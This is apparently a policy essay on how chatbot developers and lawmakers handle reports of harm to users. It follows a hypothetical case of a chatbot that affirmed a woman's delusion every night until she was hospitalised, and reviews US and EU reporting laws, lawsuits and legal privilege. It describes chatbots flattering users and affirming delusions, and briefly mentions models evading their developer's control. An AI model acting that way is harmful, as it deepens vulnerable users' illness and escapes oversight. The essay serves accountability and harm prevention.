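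The post-mortem also has to explain why nobody stopped the harm. The developer's release tests used only short conversations. Its detector flagged Nora four weeks in a row, but the flags went into a weekly statistic and no employee was responsible for acting on them. The company therefore commits to two changes. By 1 March, the head of model testing will add 600 trials on long, delusional conversations to every release, and the company will hold back any version that affirms the delusion in more than 1% of them. By 1 April, the head of user safety will have clinicians review any account that the detector flags in two consecutive weeks. Outsiders could check on each date whether the company had made the change.

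To assess the impact, the developer would count the user accounts in which either version affirmed a similar belief, and invite those users to join a follow-up study. The developer would report the count as an estimate of exposure, alongside Nora's hospital stay as one reported outcome to which the chatbot may have contributed.

Most of this could be public. Google keeps anything that might identify a user out of even its internal post-mortems, and removing Nora's name would not be enough to meet that standard. Suppose a country has 60 million people, and 20 in every 100,000 adults there enter hospital with a first psychosis each year. About 400,000 of its people are women aged 38, so about 80 of these women are admitted each year, or one or two a week. Anyone who knew Nora could recognise her from her age, her sex and the week of her admission. If the developer wrote only "an adult" and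 gave the quarter instead of the week, she would be one of about 2,400 people.

The developer would also have to remove the coded messages on the train, because her sister may have told friends about them. Other engineers can work out what to test from "a belief that strangers were communicating with the user". The developer should also paraphrase the transcript, and date the public timeline by its own releases instead of by what happened to Nora each night. An independent investigator could read the full version with her consent, once she is well enough to give it. The developer doesn't need that consent to publish the test results and the two actions, so it could publish them while she is still in hospital.

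## Legal duties to report

OpenAI explained what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, though no law required it to. Lawmakers have since begun to require chatbot companies to report on suicide and self-harm. Most of these duties cover yearly totals or written procedures, and very few cover individual users' cases. Most do not cover Nora's case, because she is an adult who became psychotic and never mentioned suicide to the chatbot.

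### California's count of crisis referrals

California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, covers companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots and video game characters. It is not entirely clear whether the definition includes a general assistant like Nora's. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the trade association TechNet thinks it does. *Supplementary Report AI Chatbots* (2026), by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites analysts who fear that the exceptions could exclude mainstream chatbots.

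Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22603*, chatbot operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027. They must state how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for controlling what the chatbot writes about suicide. The reports may not contain personal information about users, and the office will post the data online. The first reports will cover 2026, so referrals made in January 2026 will appear in the public data about a year and a half later.

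Earlier drafts would have produced more informative figures. One version, reproduced by LegiPlex, required operators to count how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, which they could have done from their logs. Built In reports that legislators also dropped a count of how often minors expressed suicidal thoughts and how often a suicide or an attempt followed. Operators could hardly have counted the suicides and attempts, since they rarely learn what happens to a user.

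### Why a referral count does not measure harm

A chatbot makes a referral when its detector recognises a message and it displays a crisis line. Suppose two operators each have 10,000 users who write about suicide in a year, and each operator makes one referral per detected user. If the first operator's detector catches 90% of these users and the second's catches 40%, the first reports 9,000 referrals and the second 4,000. The second operator's chatbot gave no crisis line to 6,000 people at risk, compared with 1,000 for the first, but a reader might take its lower referral count to mean that it is safer.

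Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes pilot studies in which language models recognised explicit suicide plans but were inconsistent with vaguer signs. In one test, a user wrote of wondering about death lately, with no method or time in mind. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis line, so a count of detected cases would leave that user out.

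The number of referrals can also rise without any increase in harm if the operator gains users or one person returns to the subject many times. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If each of those replies had counted as a referral, they would have added more than 100 to the company's yearly total, which would not have included his death.

Dividing referrals by the number of users would remove one of these problems. But the law restricts the report to the listed items, so operators would have to publish the number of users somewhere else. Comparing companies would still be difficult, because the law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't define them. Hanson knows of no accurate, widely validated method that works at scale outside clinical care, so each operator will probably choose its own threshold.

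The figure could still have some use. If one operator's referrals halved in a year while its number of users stayed the same, a regulator would have reason to ask whether the detector had changed. To judge whether the chatbot handled these conversations well, the regulator would also need test results showing how often the detector misses a person at risk and what the chatbot writes after giving the crisis line.

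Nora would not appear in the count, because a chatbot that affirmed her delusion every night for six weeks would add no referrals. The operator could still comply fully with the law.

### The other state laws of 2026

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws in 2026 by June, although it names only eleven. JCOTS counted 16 states with chatbot legislation by the end of July. All the laws in MultiState's tally require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves. Hanson writes that most laws with such protocols also require operators to publish their total referrals online or report them to a state agency, so other states now share California's measurement problem.

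Oregon's SB 1546 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Miller Nash's *Oregon’s New AI Companion Law*, operators must disclose their protocols and the number of referrals each year. They must also describe how clinical best practices guide the chatbot when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. This requirement is useful because OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. However, operators don't have to show that their approach works.

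Lawyers disagree about where the Oregon reports go. Miller Nash writes that operators in Oregon and Washington must publish the information online instead of sending it to a state agency. JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546* cites the final text of the Oregon law as requiring yearly reports to the Oregon Health Authority. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) refers only to "annual filings". The difference matters for enforcement because a health agency can see who has failed to file a report, while someone would have to check operators' websites to find out who has failed to publish one.

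Some states have no obvious reporting duty. The title of the act the Georgia General Assembly passed lists disclosures, age checks, privacy tools and a suicide protocol, but no reports. Tennessee's SB 1580, as Orrick summarises it, forbids AI systems to present themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

The protocols also differ. According to MultiState, Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island include threats to other people. In Connecticut or Rhode Island, the chatbot might have had to refer Nora to a crisis service if she had written that she meant to violently confront the strangers on her train. Her belief that they were sending her messages would not alone have required a referral.

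### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, contains the package's main duties for chatbots. It supplements the yearly counts required by SB 243, and most of its provisions protect only users under 18.

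The law creates two ways to report an incident. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must let outsiders report child safety incidents directly to it. By 1 January 2028, the state's Attorney General must set up a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) does not limit the public channel to complaints about children, so Nora's sister could probably use it. But she would be reporting the case to the state herself, and the developer would have no duty to add the model version or its test results.

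A separate provision applies when an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". The operator must then tell a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant conversations in a usable form for at least three years, but it does not have to tell the state. The quoted words could mean either that the conversations caused the harm or that the operator learned of the harm from them. Under the second reading, a letter from a bereaved parent might not trigger the duty. The provision could still preserve evidence that an investigator would otherwise lose, including in cases that never reach a court.

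If a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, the legal text lets the chatbot's operator either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher instead writes that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

Most of the information that reaches the Attorney General will come from audits. An independent auditor checks whether the operator has followed the law, and the operator sends the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days of receiving the audit report. The summary must cover the company's policies, its tests of safeguards, its internal controls and any material departures from the law. It does not have to include the number of children harmed. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on what happens to another bill,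 AB 1405, but these duties are the same in both.

Legislators removed several provisions that would have given outsiders more information. The committee's analysis describes the bill as it stood at the start of July.

| | Bill in July 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Every year | Every two years, and before some risky updates. The first is due by 2029 for existing chatbots |
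| Smaller operators | No exemption in the analysis | Exempt until 2032 if yearly revenue is below $500 million |
| Full audit report | To the Attorney General every time | Only if the Attorney General requests it for cause |
| What the public sees | A yearly report by the Attorney General | A high-level summary on the operator's website |
| Researchers | Access to anonymised, aggregated audit data | No special access |
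| Incident reports from outsiders | Open to others who use the channel | No duty to show them to others |

The final law also requires much less than 42 state attorneys general requested from AI developers in a nonbinding letter quoted in the committee's analysis. They asked companies to log incidents and repairs publicly, publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy, and notify users whom sycophantic or delusional replies might have harmed. To meet the last request, the developer would have had to contact Nora once it confirmed the flaw.

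### Virginia's covered incidents

The American proposal closest to a drug-safety report came from Virginia. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), in its February version, applies to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. They would have to report a "covered incident" to the state's Attorney General within 15 days of learning about it. An incident is covered if a user suffered one of these harms as a result of interactions with a chatbot:

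- death
- a suicide attempt
- self-harm that needs medical attention
- a psychiatric emergency that leads to urgent medical treatment
- a serious physical injury that needs medical attention

The list covers Nora's case because it includes adults and psychiatric emergencies, and a psychosis that puts someone in hospital is a psychiatric emergency whether or not she is suicidal. A doctor or a family can observe each item on the list, so nobody has to decide how much distress counts as severe. If her sister's email reached the developer on 1 March, the report would be due by 16 March.

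The weak point is the requirement that the harm be one "arising from interactions with a chatbot". A developer that blamed Nora's lack of sleep or an undetected illness could conclude that no covered incident had occurred. The US rule for drug companies avoids this problem by requiring reports whether or not anyone thinks the drug was responsible. Virginia could do the same by covering any listed harm that a user, relative or clinician reports as possibly connected to a chatbot.

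The report would contain the date of the incident, the date the company learned of it, a short description, the reason for suspecting a connection, and the company's response. The operator could send corrections within 60 days. The bill does not require the report to include the model version, the length of use or other possible causes. The developer could easily look up the version, and without it the Attorney General could not check whether one update had produced an unusual number of cases of psychosis.

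As introduced in January, the bill in the Virginia General Assembly would have required the report to describe any changes to the product's design. It applied only to chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use, and only when the operator had "actual knowledge" of an incident. That term included information from a communication or an internal investigation, but excluded what the company should have known but didn't. The February version drops the definition and refers only to "knowledge". Either wording gives a company some reason not to investigate, since it has no duty to report an incident it doesn't know about. The penalty of up to $50,000 a day for non-compliance might strengthen that incentive.

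Legislators postponed SB 796 instead of passing it, and sent it to JCOTS for study with House bill HB 635. In August 2026, JCOTS recommended reintroducing legislation and set out several options for reporting.

| | SB 796, February version | HB 635 | Options from JCOTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Individual covered incidents | Incidents that users report, safety tests, and figures such as mental health referrals | Adverse incidents, bad replies in crises, crisis referrals and user complaints |
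| Recipient | Attorney General | The public | State health and mental health departments |
| Timing | Within 15 days | Figures every quarter | Complaints every year, no deadline for incidents |
| What the public sees | Totals, if the Attorney General publishes them | An anonymised catalogue of incidents | Not specified |

Health department staff are better placed than prosecutors to judge whether a psychosis has other likely causes, which is a clear advantage of sending them the reports. JCOTS also suggests that the mental health department collect data on crises linked to digital harms from Virginia's community services boards, which provide local mental health care. These data could include Nora's crisis even if nobody wrote to the developer. But the JCOTS proposal has no 15-day deadline, and its examples of adverse incidents include the number of crisis referrals. Reporting that number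 would have the same problems as California's count.

JCOTS also proposes to review the quality of the reports after a year and recommend improvements, which seems wise for a new kind of report. It admits that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law, so the 15-day deadline could not do much good until somebody hired people who can understand the reports.

### The European Union

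The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on serious incidents. One of them, Article 73, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These incidents include a death or serious harm to a person's health, if the system directly or indirectly led to it. The definition does not limit health to physical health. Providers must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died.

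Nora's hospital stay could meet this definition, but her chatbot would probably not count as high-risk. That category mainly covers listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 can have little effect before then because it depends on systems being classified as high-risk.

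The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, published in September 2025, interprets indirect harm broadly. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the system can have indirectly led to the injury even though the doctor made the decision. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could indirectly harm a patient who stops taking medication on its advice.

Article 55 is more relevant to general-purpose chatbots. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

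A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, explains how developers can comply. It explicitly covers serious harm to mental health. Developers have 15 days after learning of their model's involvement to make an initial report of such harm, or 10 days if someone died. This applies even if they only suspect with reasonable likelihood that the model contributed. The full report, which would resemble a confidential post-mortem, should identify the model, describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm. It should also mention relevant patterns such as near misses.

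If Nora lived in the EU and her chatbot ran on one of these models, her case could well qualify. Her sister's email and the transcript would give the developer reason to suspect a link, and the developer would not have to prove one. If she had used a companion app built on another company's model, the duty would fall on the model's developer, which may know nothing about the app's users. Neither the Act nor the code requires anyone to publish these reports, so outsiders can't tell whether developers treat a single user's psychosis as reportable.

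### Laws written for catastrophes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries.

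The law was a response to fears of mass casualties, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

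One death can be enough under another part of the definition, but only if it results from stolen model weights or from a loss of control over the model. A chatbot that encourages a suicide while working as its developer built it fits neither description. Nora's psychosis fits even less well, because this part requires death or "bodily injury". If a faulty update made 60 users psychotic, the number would exceed 50 and a lawyer might argue that the update was a single incident, but the model would still not have done anything on the list.

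New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. After amendments in 2026, its definitions are similar, so it would exclude the same cases. SB 3261, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, also sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. For laws of this kind to cover psychological harm, legislators would have to add ordinary conversation to the list of ways a model can cause harm, even if they lowered the threshold to one person.

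### Chatbots as medical devices

Medical-device law already requires reports about individual patients. In the United States, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The deadline shortens to five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, so this is one of the few rules that cover near misses. The FDA publishes most of these reports in a searchable database, without patients' names.

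These duties depend on the product's intended use. Software that a company offers for treating depression can be a medical device, though the FDA had not authorised any mental health device based on generative AI when its advisers discussed the subject in November 2025. A general assistant usually isn't a medical device, even if many people use it as a therapist, so a developer can avoid these duties by not claiming to treat anyone. Nora used a general-purpose chatbot, so its developer would not have to report anything to the FDA.

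Adam's Law partly relies on the same boundary. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children, unless the product is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a device. Any chatbot that legally offers treatment to Californian children should therefore be subject to device reporting, but the law doesn't ensure this for chatbots that treat adults.

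Europe also requires reports from device makers, generally within 15 days for serious incidents and 10 days for deaths. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73 of the AI Act leaves harm to patients' health to those device rules.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, according to JCOTS. JCOTS summarized four federal bills, and none of the summaries mentions a duty to report incidents. The KIDS Act had advanced furthest, passing the House of Representatives. It would require chatbots to offer minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, and the CHATBOT Act would stop companies from advertising a chatbot as a licensed professional.

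The SAFE BOTs Act would commission a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. A study that follows users over time could provide evidence that incident reports can't, such as a comparison with young people who don't use chatbots. But the bill would also block state laws on the same matters. Depending on how courts interpreted that clause, it could remove some state duties without replacing them with a federal reporting system.

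### Industry's objections

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the July version of SB 1119 partly because of how it defined harm. The bill covered severe psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child". In a letter about an earlier version, CalChamber (2026) argued that children's resilience varies so widely that auditors and companies would have to guess how a hypothetical child might react. This criticism is fair, and the phrase remains in the final law. The problem is much smaller for incident reports, which can rely on observable events such as the hospital treatment in Virginia's list.

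The industry also objected that audits would be expensive and expose business secrets. TechNet pointed out that legislators had already removed an audit requirement from SB 243 after companies raised these concerns. Adam's Law addresses these objections with less frequent audits, confidential reports and permission to redact trade secrets. These concessions protect companies but leave the public with little more than a summary written by the operator.

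The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that small companies would bear disproportionate costs, and the final law exempts those with less than $500 million in revenue until 2032. But revenue is a poor measure of risk, and exempting smaller companies could leave out some of the most dangerous products. JCOTS cites a 2025 study in which researchers posed as adolescents in crisis on 25 chatbots. Companion products had fewer safeguards than general assistants and handled the crises worse. A one-page report after a death or hospital admission would cost a startup far less than an audit, so legislators could exempt small companies from audits but still require them to report incidents.

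TechNet also complained that California was adding new duties before anyone knew whether SB 243 worked, since the reports that law requires do not begin until July 2027. But waiting for those reports would not settle the question, because a count of referrals can't show whether fewer users came to harm. JCOTS points instead to social media, where companies kept their data to themselves and legislators waited years for evidence. It concedes that there is little evidence yet that particular chatbot designs cause harm across a population. That lack of evidence is a stronger reason to require reports than to require any particular design.

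Privacy is a more serious difficulty. Hanson notes that detecting suicidal thoughts means inferring a user's mental health from conversations, and that Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of such inferences. Requiring operators to search for every possible delusion would take even more surveillance. Virginia's 15-day report could avoid most of this surveillance if the duty began only when someone told the company about a death or an admission. The January version of the bill explicitly did not require operators to collect extra information when warning emergency services about a user in imminent danger, and legislators could extend that protection to incident reports.

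Companies could also challenge reporting laws under the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that X was likely to win its challenge to a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech. A law that required chatbot companies to report when a user was hospitalized, and which model the user had been using, seems easier to defend because it would not require them to take a position on controversial content.

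Some companies support regulation, as OpenAI did with Adam's Law. In *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (2026), a notice from the law firm ZwillGen, the firm's lawyer Kandi Parsons explains that safeguards take money and effort, so companies generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements. This reasoning may apply even more to incident reports, because a developer that voluntarily publishes its cases can look more dangerous than a rival that publishes nothing. If every developer has to report, publishing cases no longer makes one developer stand out.

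## What keeps developers from adopting these practices

A developer that investigated Nora's breakdown and published its findings would take several risks. Her lawyers could use the findings in court, her friends might recognise her in them, and competitors that published nothing would look safer. Hospitals, airlines and software companies have faced similar problems, and lawmakers have found partial remedies for some of them.

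### The lawsuits and investigations

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of the private lawsuits over ChatGPT in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most make claims against OpenAI for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must show that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law.

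Some of the newer plaintiffs survived. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents them, announced suits in October on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Both are recovering. If Nora sued, her case would closely resemble theirs.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states' examples of harm include encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide.

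The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened two inquiries. In September 2025 it used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner, had encouraged such a study and noted that employees might have warned the companies that they were doing too little to protect young users.

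The second inquiry is about possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that each demand is more than 50 pages long and that the agency plans to make executives testify.

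Plaintiffs have already used companies' disclosures against them. Bernard and Hendrix note that the state suits cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving rogue AI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against five AI companies, lists similar incidents in its first paragraph. A lawyer advising a developer on whether to publish a post-mortem about a user's psychosis would probably mention both examples, though neither concerns psychological harm.

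### What a court can demand

In an American civil case, each side can use a process called discovery to make the other hand over relevant documents before trial, including documents that the jury may never see. An internal report on Nora's case would be relevant to her claim and probably to the claims of other users with similar delusions. The National Law Review predicts that the plaintiffs suing OpenAI will ask for its internal safety evaluations and records of known risks.

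Internal advice can become central to a lawsuit. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, victims and their families sued OpenAI over the shooter's violent conversations with ChatGPT. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a newer allegation that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this. If the allegation is true, a written recommendation would be strong evidence for the plaintiffs, who would have much less to use if the team had recommended nothing.

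A company's knowledge matters most when plaintiffs claim that it failed to warn them. In a federal suit over a murder-suicide, Judge Seeborg pointed out that such a claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. Suppose Nora's developer writes in March that long conversations make its chatbot more likely to affirm delusions. A user who falls ill in May can use that document to show that the company knew of the risk. But if the company also published a warning in March, it has a better defense against that user's claim than if it had kept quiet. Fear of liability therefore gives a company more reason to avoid investigating than to hide what it finds.

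Companies can protect some documents by involving lawyers. Confidential communications made to get legal advice are privileged, and documents prepared because of a lawsuit have weaker protection. The bank Capital One tried to rely on the weaker protection after a data breach in 2019. A court ordered it to hand over an outside firm's analysis of the breach, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway, and partly because it had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. A post-mortem is most useful when many people read it, but sharing it widely can weaken its legal protection.

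Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators, and found that lawyers often tell breach investigators not to put recommendations in writing, or not to write a final report at all. AI developers could easily copy this practice. Wei and Heim cite the study to warn that reporting rules are less useful if companies keep fewer records. Software makers that are open about vulnerabilities therefore aren't always open about what happened when someone exploited one.

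US evidence rules protect safety repairs more than the analysis behind them. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might delay a repair because it would look like an admission of fault. A plaintiff can still mention the repair for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company denies that. Courts have generally not extended the protection to the analysis that led to the repair. If Nora's developer adds a test for delusional conversations, the jury usually won't hear about the test as proof of fault, but it may well read the memo explaining why the company needed one.

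California's rule is narrower, which matters because most of the suits against OpenAI are there. It excludes later repairs as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", and in 1974 the state's supreme court decided that this does not cover strict liability. The jury in that case could hear that the manufacturer had switched the vehicle's gearbox from aluminium to iron after the accident. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore also determine whether juries hear about OpenAI's later improvements as evidence of a defect. California legislators could remove this disincentive to make improvements by adopting the broader federal wording.

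### What settlements withhold

Trials can reveal a great deal, but many cases settle first. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). According to ABC17 News, these were Megan Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. Dawn reported that the parties did not disclose the terms.

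Garcia's suit had been a promising source of evidence because, according to Bloomberg Government, the judge had let most of her claims proceed. A trial might have revealed what was in the company's records of her son's conversations and what its staff knew at the time. The case settled instead, which may have been the best outcome for the family. Character.AI and the plaintiffs' lawyers later promised to work together on youth safety, but other developers can't learn from that promise what to test.

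Wei and Heim note that makers of other products have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects from the public. One remedy is to limit secrecy about hazards while letting the parties keep the payment private. Since 1990, Florida has barred its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard. That statute does not clearly bind federal courts, where Garcia sued, so a similar federal rule would be more useful for cases like hers.

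### Learning and accountability

Lawsuits are meant to hold companies responsible and post-mortems to help people learn. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and found that a single reporting system rarely does both. The two goals call for opposite designs. Someone who might be fined for a mistake has little reason to volunteer it, and a regulator that promises never to punish anyone gives up its main means of enforcement. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers who want both may need to build separate systems.

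The best-known system for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and close calls to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes details that identify the reporter before sharing a report, and the FAA generally can't use the report to punish the person who filed it. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards not found through any other source.

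The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so a pilot can't get immunity by reporting a crash to NASA. A chatbot version with the same limits would cover flaws and near misses but not Nora's hospital stay. It would still cover most of what there is to learn. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

Aviation and AI also differ in what people risk by filing a report. Most aviation reports come from individuals, and the FAA can encourage pilots to report by agreeing not to fine them or suspend their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose, so an employee who thought an update was "slightly off", as some of OpenAI's testers did in April 2025, would worry more about the employer's reaction or a later subpoena. A confidential channel for AI staff would need to protect them from both.

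American railways tried to copy aviation's confidential reporting system and mostly failed. NASA runs both systems, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined theirs, and some left because they thought it wasn't working. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers might be equally hard to recruit. Developers compete more fiercely than airlines, have been reluctant to share technical information, and have almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. Confidentiality therefore seems necessary for this kind of reporting but not sufficient.

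Mandatory reporting systems can work better than their reputation suggests. Wei and Heim cite a study of US laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care when they knew they would have to report. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

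A workable arrangement for chatbots might look like this:

| | Confidential system for learning | Mandatory system for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers' staff, clinicians, users and relatives | The developer |
| What they report | Flaws and near misses | Deaths, suicide attempts and hospital admissions |
| Who receives it | A body with no power to punish | A health regulator |
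| What the public sees | Patterns and warnings, without names | Counts by company and model version |
| Nora's case | A tester notices before her breakdown that the model affirms delusions | The developer learns that she is in hospital |

### Protecting reports without hiding evidence

Hospitals had the same fear of lawsuits that AI developers have now. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. The survey measured only what physicians said they would do, and they may have overstated the effect of this protection. There is no comparable survey of AI developers' staff.

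Congress gave hospitals such a protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital analyses what went wrong and sends the analysis to a patient safety organisation, an independent body listed by the government. The organisation compares reports from many hospitals and advises them on how to prevent similar events. The analysis is privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally can't demand it or show it to a jury. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that 80% of those believed its feedback had helped prevent harm. The 80% figure reflects the hospitals' own opinion and doesn't measure how many patients the law has protected.

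Patients' lawyers object that such a privilege can hide the best evidence from the people it concerns. A family may know that someone died but be unable to learn that staff had warned about the danger for months. Supporters reply that the law protects only the new analysis. Medical records, bills and other original documents stay open to discovery, so a lawyer can have an independent doctor read them and work out what happened. Hospitals have sometimes tried to extend the privilege too far. In 2017 Florida's supreme court rejected a hospital's attempt to use it for reports that state law already required.

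The reply is weaker for chatbots because their transcripts leave out more than medical records do. A medical record usually shows which drug a patient received and when, but Nora's transcript doesn't show which version of the model she was using, how that version performed in tests or whether a detector had flagged her. If "original records" meant only the transcript, her lawyer would lack most of what an expert would need. A privilege for chatbot reports should therefore explicitly leave the transcript, version records, test results and detector flags open to discovery.

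| Document | Can Nora's lawyer demand it now? | With a privilege limited to new analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and account log | Yes | Yes |
| Model version, test results and detector flags | Yes | Yes, if the law lists them as original records |
| Post-mortem written for the developer's own use | Usually, unless lawyers commissioned it for legal advice or because of a lawsuit | The same as now |
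| Analysis written for an independent safety body | Usually | No |

A similar distinction applies to plane crashes. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on probable cause in a suit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. An independent board for deaths linked to chatbots could work the same way and publish its conclusions, which a privilege based on secrecy would prevent.

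Companies also feared being sued for passing on warnings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addressed this by protecting them from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they shared technical signs of an attack with each other or the government, provided they first removed unrelated personal information. A similar law could let a chatbot developer tell its competitors about a prompt that defeats safeguards against self-harm. It would be of little use for sharing case reports, because they are mostly personal information.

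This law also shows that legal protection achieves little on its own. The homeland security department's inspector general found that the number of warnings shared through the government's main exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the protection was in force. Congress then let the law lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 before renewing it temporarily. Companies are unlikely to build a reporting routine around a protection that may lapse again.

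The simplest legal remedy is a one-sentence clause stating that filing a report is not an admission that the product caused the harm. US rules for drug and device makers include one. The clause doesn't stop a plaintiff from obtaining the report, but it makes it harder to present filing it as a confession. The state laws on chatbots could include the same clause without affecting what families can learn.

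### Intimate transcripts

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, which makes transcripts valuable as evidence but dangerous to store. Character.AI's records, for example, include private conversations about mental health and relationships, some of them with characters that claimed to be therapists. In October 2026, during the company's bankruptcy, a group of 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of the company (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

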